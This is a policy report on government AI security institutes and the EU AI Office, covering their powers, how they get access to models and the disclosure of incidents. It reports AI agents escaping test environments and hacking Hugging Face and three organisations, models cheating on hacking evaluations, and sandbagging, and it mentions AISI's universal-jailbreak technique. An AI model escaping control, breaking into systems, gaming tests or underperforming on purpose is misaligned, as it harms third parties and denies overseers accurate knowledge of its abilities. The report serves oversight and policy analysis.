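# Government AI security institutes and AI regulators: mandate, access to models and disclosure of incidents

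## What AI security institutes are and how they differ from regulators

An AI security institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models and advises on them. Unlike a regulator, it has no legal power to require things of companies or penalise them if they refuse. Britain set up the first institute in 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore followed its model, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

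The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and adopted a longer name in the autumn of 2026. In both countries, the officials who know the models best have no legal power over the companies that build them. The European Union gave the supervision of general-purpose AI models to a regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and works under the EU AI Act.

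### What the institutes test

The institutes mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available. The models in this category change quickly. In spring 2026, AISI counted OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks, and by late September it was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. By February 2024, AISI had begun pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before the public can use it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

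Many frontier models now run as AI agents, which work through many steps on their own with tools such as a code editor or the internet. Agents are hard to test. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only the finished booking may pass the agent despite a huge mistake along the way, so someone has to check every step.

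Evaluators measure how well an agent can hack by putting it in a cyber range, a simulated computer network. There the agent must carry out a whole attack, from gaining initial access to reaching the final objective, and a model that does well on simpler tests, which set one puzzle at a time, can still fail. Early in 2026, AISI reported on seven language models it had tested in two ranges it had built. GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

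Safeguards are measures to stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. One common kind is the classifier, a filter that detects and blocks such requests. Evaluators test versions of a model with weakened safeguards or none to learn what it could do for an attacker if the safeguards failed. Developers frequently supply such versions to CAISI. Evaluators also attack the safeguards to learn how well they hold. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards across many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

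Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an institute needs no permission to test it, and no government can recall it after release. CAISI has assessed several, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. If the narrower gap persists, a government that learns of a dangerous hacking ability in a new closed model has perhaps half a year before people can download a model with similar ability.

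### Four questions that pick out a regulator

A public body's name is a poor guide to what it can do. It is more useful to ask whether the body can make rules that bind companies, compel them to hand over information or open a model to inspection, restrict a product or take it off the market, or impose penalties.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety agency, meets all four criteria, unlike the AI bodies. The Associated Press, comparing it with CAISI, noted that it runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. It can also order recalls and seek fines.

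| Body | Legal footing | Makes binding rules | Compels information or access | Restricts products | Imposes penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Part of a ministry, no statute | No | No | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | Part of NIST, no statute of its own | No | No | No | No |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | AI Basic Act | No | No | No | No |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Part of a public agency, no statute of its own | No | No | No | No |
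| AI Office (EU) | EU AI Act | Partly: it prepares rules that the Commission adopts | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, through the Commission |

The evidence for the British and American rows is clear enough. The OECD classifies Britain's AISI as an advisory body. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy news site Transformer, noted that AISI lacks direct regulatory powers and that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the American CAISI.

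Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute that studies risks, develops evaluation methods and works with foreign counterparts. The same act gives the minister, not the institute, the power to investigate a company, order it to stop or correct a violation, and fine it. The Korean institute therefore has a firmer legal basis than AISI or CAISI but no more power over companies.

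A government can restrict a company's models even if its AI security institute lacks that power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The block lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Anthropic held technical meetings with CAISI's director. Yet Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which it attributed to a contest between presidential advisers and cabinet members.

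### AISI

AISI began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. According to its own progress reports, within eleven weeks it had recruited an advisory board that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and by the end of October it had tripled the capacity of its research team. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

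The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The OECD dates the change to January, but Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced it in February at the Munich Security Conference. The OECD describes a broader mandate, which added AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses to the institute's original work on frontier models, but the government's announcement also ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech.

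AISI has never had a statute of its own. It is a unit of a ministry, and its staff answer to a minister. At the end of 2026 it is less clear than it used to be which ministry that is, though the answer makes no difference to AISI's powers. AISI's website names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but a House of Commons committee now scrutinises a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Commons departmental committees follow the departments that exist, so the most likely explanation is that AISI has moved to the new department with the rest of the government's science and technology work and that its website is out of date.

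Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, directed the institute in its first years. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. AISI has expertise and, through Leung, a direct link to the prime minister. One of its web pages still lists "over 30" technical staff, a long-outdated figure that matches a May 2024 progress report. In July 2026, Transformer counted more than three times as many staff at AISI as at CAISI.

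Estimates of AISI's budget come mostly from comparisons with CAISI, its American counterpart. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies some $80 million for AISI. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which implies almost $90 million. Its ratio is lower because it credits CAISI with about $15 million for the year, counting the same $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

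AFP reported on 24 October 2026, in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, that the government would invest an additional £120 million in AISI and £100 million in a new national AI Biosecurity Lab. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. AFP did not report over how many years AISI would receive the £120 million. It would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in a single year, or increase it by about half if spread over four.

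### CAISI

The Biden administration founded the American body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* quotes him presenting the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", although the body had never had the power to regulate. It continued to evaluate frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks much as before.

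The Department of Commerce also kept CAISI inside NIST and told it to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. CAISI takes direction from the commerce secretary, Lutnick, who made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated its voluntary agreements with developers to reflect his directives and the president's AI Action Plan. Other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. These experts regularly give feedback and may join evaluations.

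Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director, while the administration was in open dispute with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The post still had no permanent holder on 8 November, according to the Associated Press.

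The centre's latest name follows from Executive Order 14434, which Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST reworded its general page on the subject the next day. The official source for the centre's new name is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST does not date the renaming, but it most probably happened between the order and 12 October, when Reuters used the new name in a report that CNA published as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

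The renaming brought no new powers. The tasks that NIST lists are essentially the same as in 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI": voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national security risks, assessments of foreign systems, and help with voluntary standards. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, takes a similar view of the order, which changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. Its one delayed effect could be a new legal definition of AI. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a definition, which only Congress can enact.

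On 4 October, five days after the order, Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead it. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), he shares the leadership with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The force is to coordinate federal policy and to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. If it uses the whole period, the report will come no earlier than February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* described the force as reporting to the president and his chief of staff. On the four questions, it is no stronger than CAISI, since its task is to coordinate and recommend.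 The Federal Trade Commission keeps its regulatory powers, even though its chairman helps lead the force.

Neither account gives CAISI a place in the force, and its own links to the White House are through other people. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the same two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the arrangement was ever put in writing, but both reports describe the centre moving away from the standards agency that houses it.

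### What ministers can change without a new law

AISI and CAISI exist because the governments in power want them to. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware observed that CAISI "still lacks permanent legal standing" and that none of the bills to give it one had passed. An administration can intervene in such a body without asking the legislature. In 2026 the White House dismissed one CAISI director, and in May its officials told CAISI to take down an announcement, published that month, of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

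In June officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The instruction did not require a vote in Congress. A national security memo from the same week left CAISI out of its section on AI threats, and in July the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The Associated Press' statement that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong, because an assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint evaluation with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 both came out after the instruction. NIST has since also announced guidance on incident readiness under the centre's new name.

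CAISI's role in the administration's own testing scheme depends just as much on the White House. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models on 3 August but had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics. Reuters says that CAISI plays a role in the framework, but outsiders cannot check how large it is, and the administration can change that role at will.

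Funding is a partial exception. Congress sets CAISI's appropriation, so a president would need its support to multiply the budget, although the technology-fund loan shows that there is some leeway. A bill before the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's present tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House appropriators allow. An unintroduced draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. British ministers have more discretion because Parliament approves spending by department, and ministers decide how much of it goes to a unit such as AISI.

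Supporters of a statute for CAISI argue that it would shield the centre from political pressure and help it attract staff. That seems right, since a law would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but it would not require AI companies to open their models or require cabinet members to read the centre's evaluations. Some people quoted by the Associated Press instead see an advantage in moving the centre closer to the president, which might bring it prominence and perhaps money. Critics worry that this would let officials alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

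The British case suggests that the lack of a statute is not the only problem. AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI, yet the documents accompanying OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 models list vulnerabilities that AISI found, and Transformer saw none there from CAISI. WSOC-TV reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AISI believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to control them. An institute with the prime minister's attention can do a good deal without legal powers, but only while ministers choose to listen. They could also withdraw the £120 million that AISI received at their discretion in October.

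### The international network

The institutes also work together through a network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the British, American, Japanese, Canadian, French, South Korean and Singaporean bodies, and the EU takes part through its AI Office, which is also a regulator. By February 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, though the OECD was still using the old name in July. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American governments had done with their own institutes in 2025, and it accurately describes the work. The members compare testing methods, publish lists of good practice and open questions, and run joint exercises, such as one on AI agents in July 2025. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work. The network has no authority over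 companies, and a method its members agree on binds a developer only if a government with the necessary powers adopts it.

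## What regulators can require of AI developers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. The Commission's AI Office carries out most of this work, and the Commission takes the formal decisions. Developers of models with "systemic risk", those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, have the heaviest duties. They must assess and reduce dangers such as help with a chemical or biological attack, hacking, mass manipulation and loss of control over the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

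### Requests for documents and information

An inquiry would normally begin with a request for information under the EU AI Act's *Article 91* (European Commission, consolidated text), which lets the Commission ask developers for the documentation they must keep and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may talk to the company first, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work.

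A developer has to answer the EU AI Office's requests for information about its models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that for some AI systems, meaning products built on a model, the office can instead send a "simple" request. A company may ignore this request, but it risks a fine if it replies with false information.

### Evaluation of the model

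Documents mostly show what a developer chose to test and write down. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself, either to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. An investigation of systemic risk does not require an earlier request for documents, so in an urgent case the AI Office could go straight to testing. On either ground, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

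Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software uses a model, and access to source code. The procedural rules that the European Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go much further. They allow the Commission to ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

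The Commission can have outside experts do the testing. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, recruit other experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, or buy an evaluation through public procurement. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The developer can object to an appointment but cannot veto it.

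### Restrictions and fines

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to meet its general duties, such as those on documentation and copyright, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Each measure must be necessary and appropriate. The article calls even the strongest measures requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine.

The Commission also needs an Article 92 evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" before it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. The legal text does not apply this test to withdrawal and recall, although some press accounts do. If a developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

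The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens any proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can order them only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the evidence appears at first sight to show an infringement.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The percentage therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request or answered it wrongly, ignored an Article 93 measure, or refused access to a model.

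A fine is unlikely to stop a release that is a week away, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, show it the documents behind them and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

### What the Commission has done since August

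The Commission used Article 91 within its first month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late because Borak had already reported them.

One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered how they complied with copyright law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about ten companies received the safety requests and about 20 received the copyright requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement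 Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that she left out some developers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. In an October interview covered by dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients.

The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious incidents in the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

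On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. It asked how many had happened, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents to the Commission but that it still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*.

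The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by then, although several news outlets had described the requests as an investigation. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected the Commission to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92, any measure under Article 93 or any fine.

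A formal case may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing, because the Act exempts research. Some lawyers say the exemption covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

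Bloomberg's sources also argued that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems safer for the Commission. Article 55, as KultureGeek describes it, requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks that come from developing them, so the duty may apply before a model is released. No court has yet ruled on either argument.

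The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react. Donald Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* that the Trump administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

### If a developer refuses a government test

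A developer can probably legally decline the AI Office's invitation to test a new frontier model while the model is still in the laboratory. The Commission says that it does not apply the rules during testing, and Articles 91 to 93 do not require a company to wait for a government test before it releases a model.

Once the model is on the EU market, the AI Office can demand the access it had invited the developer to give. It would probably begin with a structured dialogue about the developer's own tests and safeguards, then send an Article 91 request for the results. If the answers were insufficient, or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it would consult the AI Board. The Commission would then adopt a decision listing the access it wanted and setting a deadline, and the developer would be breaking the law if it refused.

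The Commission could respond with a fine of up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. But a fine would not give the AI Office access to the model, and Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to seize the weights. A rich developer with something to hide might therefore prefer to pay the fine.

Article 93 is the bigger threat to the developer, although the developer's refusal to allow an evaluation makes it harder to use. The Commission could not order the developer to reduce a systemic risk, because that requires an evaluation. It could still ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but it would have to show that this was necessary and appropriate for a model it had never tested, and the developer would very likely challenge the decision in court.

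For interim measures, the refusal might count as the infringement, but the Commission would also need evidence of an urgent risk. That evidence could come from the developer's documents, an incident, or an institute in another country that had tested the model.

No British law obliges a developer to give government testers access to a frontier model. If a developer refused, AISI could ask again and a minister could complain in public, but neither could compel access.

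In the United States, testing by CAISI is also voluntary, as is testing under the White House's August framework. The federal government can put pressure on companies in other ways. According to Dagens PS, it used export restrictions to block Anthropic's Mythos in June. A developer might agree to a test because it fears similar treatment, even though no federal law requires the test.

### Audits under state law

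Some American states want outsiders to check AI developers, which the federal government does not require. Illinois SB 315, for example, provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A state with such a law does not need its own testing body. An audit will reveal more if the auditor can test the models instead of only reading the developer's paperwork.

Among California's measures from 2026, SB 813 deals with independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with the registration and conduct of AI auditors. Such rules matter because an auditor who hopes for another contract from a developer has a reason to be lenient.

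### China's review before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. If the developer in the example refused, it could not lawfully launch the service in China.

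The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover an escape during internal testing. Some lawyers believe the EU Act does not cover one either. The review also concentrates on content, including political content, so a completed filing is weak evidence that anyone has examined how well a model can hack or help make a weapon.

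### The FTC's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI law to enforce, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. It can also compel companies to produce documents and give testimony. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories.

These powers let the FTC compare a company's public statements about safety with its internal records and take action if the statements misled customers. It could also treat careless security as unfair if it caused consumers substantial harm. It mostly deals with conduct that has already happened. It cannot make a developer submit a model for testing before release, and it has no specialist unit like CAISI to test one.

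### Does the AI Office have the expertise?

Critics of the EU's approach argue that legal powers are of little use to a regulator that cannot test the models itself. Staff numbers support this criticism. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit responsible for the most advanced models. Dagens PS puts the unit at about 35 of the AI Office's roughly 145 staff, and suggests that the work probably needs more than 150. None of these figures separates engineers from lawyers and administrators, so the number who can evaluate a frontier model is probably lower.

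At the end of July, AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The existing unit is nearly the same size, so the report may describe the same team.

Recruitment has been difficult, partly because the EU's fixed pay scales cannot match industry salaries. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but no direct background in AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

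A small staff also has to choose which risks to examine. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its resources on hacking and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

The Commission says that developers and outside experts can do much of the testing. Delescluse has said that the Commission has ways to make companies use the most advanced evaluation methods. Virkkunen concedes that the models are becoming harder to assess and that the work takes much talent and time. She told TVN24 that this is why the Commission sent companies guidance on external evaluation along with its requests. The AI Office has also held a workshop on who is qualified and independent enough to do these evaluations, and published the European Commission's report *Requirements for qualified independent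 external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

It is reasonable for the AI Office to rely on outside testers, since a financial regulator does not audit every bank's accounts itself. But outside testers make mistakes. Anthropic's three break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, after its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured an environment and left the model with real internet access. The AI Office therefore needs someone who knows enough to recognise a bad evaluation.

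*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points to another weakness. Developers still decide largely for themselves what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose that these are decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. This would give officials a closer view but require many more of the specialists the AI Office already struggles to hire.

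Legal powers can be useful even to a small regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer the Commission's questions and could face a large fine for a false answer. But a request for information can only reveal what a company knows, and Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

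## How an institute gets access to an unreleased model

AISI and CAISI rely on developers to voluntarily give them access to unreleased frontier models. Usually an institute and a developer sign a general agreement, the developer later offers a particular model for a limited time, and the institute reports its findings to the developer before release. The parties have published few of the terms, so most of what outsiders know comes from announcements, ministers' statements and the press.

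### The agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. NIST described them at the time as memoranda of understanding that gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. Meta, which also builds frontier models, was not among them.

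NIST's announcement of the May agreements is the fullest public description of the current terms. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, do research with the developers and test models in classified settings. In those settings, government experts can presumably use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods that they could not type into a company's own systems.

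NIST did not publish the agreements themselves, so outsiders cannot tell which models a company has promised to offer, how much notice it must give, how long CAISI may keep a model or how either side can end the arrangement. They also do not know which clauses changed in the renegotiation.

Britain's AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". The British government also signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. Both memoranda are public but not legally binding, and they cover economic growth and public services as well as security.

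In a December 2025 research memorandum with AISI, Google DeepMind promised to share models, data and ideas and to publish jointly with the institute, on subjects such as how to monitor a model's reasoning. In May 2026, on the same day as CAISI's agreement with Microsoft, AISI announced a collaboration with the company on evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and researching society's resilience. As far as the public terms show, none of these arrangements requires a company to submit a particular model by a particular date.

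The two institutes also have an agreement with each other, made in April 2024, to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year they had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In return for access, an institute can offer a developer government expertise about attackers, which few private testers have. Euronews' *Tech giants agree to US government AI testing* (2026) reported that Microsoft expected CAISI's evaluations to help it stay ahead of risks such as AI cyberattacks.

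### Who chooses the model and the date

It is mostly up to the developer to start the process, because only it knows which models are nearly ready. AISI does not claim to test every release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

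NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 includes tests done both before and after release. The British figure is also hard to interpret. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, said in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He gave the same figure six months later, although AISI had continued testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither institute publishes how many models it asked for and did not get, so outsiders cannot work out how often developers refuse.

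Since June 2026, an executive order on AI security has given the United States a further route to access. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order gives the final word to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

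If the model qualifies, the order invites the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft specified 90 days. The government's access comes before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. American agencies therefore get access before an allied body such as AISI.

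Companies can decline to take part. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or preclearance, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the government cannot veto a launch. But Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* argues that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, since a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The June block on Anthropic's models supports this argument.

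Officials finished the framework for testing models under the order in August, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests concern cyberattacks. Wang found that officials had not disclosed when companies would begin to use the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. It is therefore unclear how the framework fits with CAISI's own agreements, or whether a developer that has satisfied one must still go through the other.

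### What the developer hands over

A tester's conclusions depend heavily on which version of the model the developer supplies. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) explains that they are the same model. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards that block certain requests about biology and hacking. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Someone who tests Fable can learn how well its safeguards hold, but will learn much less about what an attacker could do without them.

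| Level of access | What a tester can conclude | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the model, and how easily the safeguards fail | Anyone, after release |
| Safeguards reduced or switched off | What the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards | CAISI, from developers with agreements; AISI, from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers) | Whether the model lacked the ability, cheated, or noticed that it was in a test | METR, from OpenAI; AISI, for OpenAI's automated safety monitors |
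| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Whether more training brings out hidden abilities or removes safeguards | AISI, on open-weight models; no public case with an unreleased closed model |
| Weights, and activations (the values the model computes as it runs) | Whether the model's internal workings reveal something that its answers hide | Any tester, on open-weight models; no public case of an institute with an unreleased closed model |

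Developers have been fairly willing to share models whose safeguards are weak or absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the two institutes in September 2025. OpenAI had given AISI versions of its models that do not refuse requests, prototypes of its safeguards, and the reasoning of its misuse monitors. Anthropic had also supplied models without safeguards and concluded that deeper access made the institutes' attacks on its defences more effective. A year later, AISI tested a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web.

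A model's written reasoning, called its reasoning traces, matters more now that test scores can be misleading. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The traces can help a tester tell a model that cannot do a task from one that is holding back, although they may not reveal everything that influences the model's answer. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, received these traces from OpenAI when it tested GPT-5 in 2025.

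There is less evidence about the deepest levels of access. AISI has fine-tuned open-weight models in its research on biology. Developers of closed models are protecting the weights, their most valuable property, because a thief who copied them would have the model.

### Time, comments and confidentiality

The institutes seldom disclose how long they had to test a model. In their 2024 joint reports, they cautioned that they had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with limited time and resources. Outside testers seemed to be getting less time by spring 2025. The Financial Times reported that April that OpenAI had cut some safety testing from months to days, but the report did not show how long AISI or the American institute had for any particular model. The 30 days in the June order are a maximum, so a developer can take part and offer much less.

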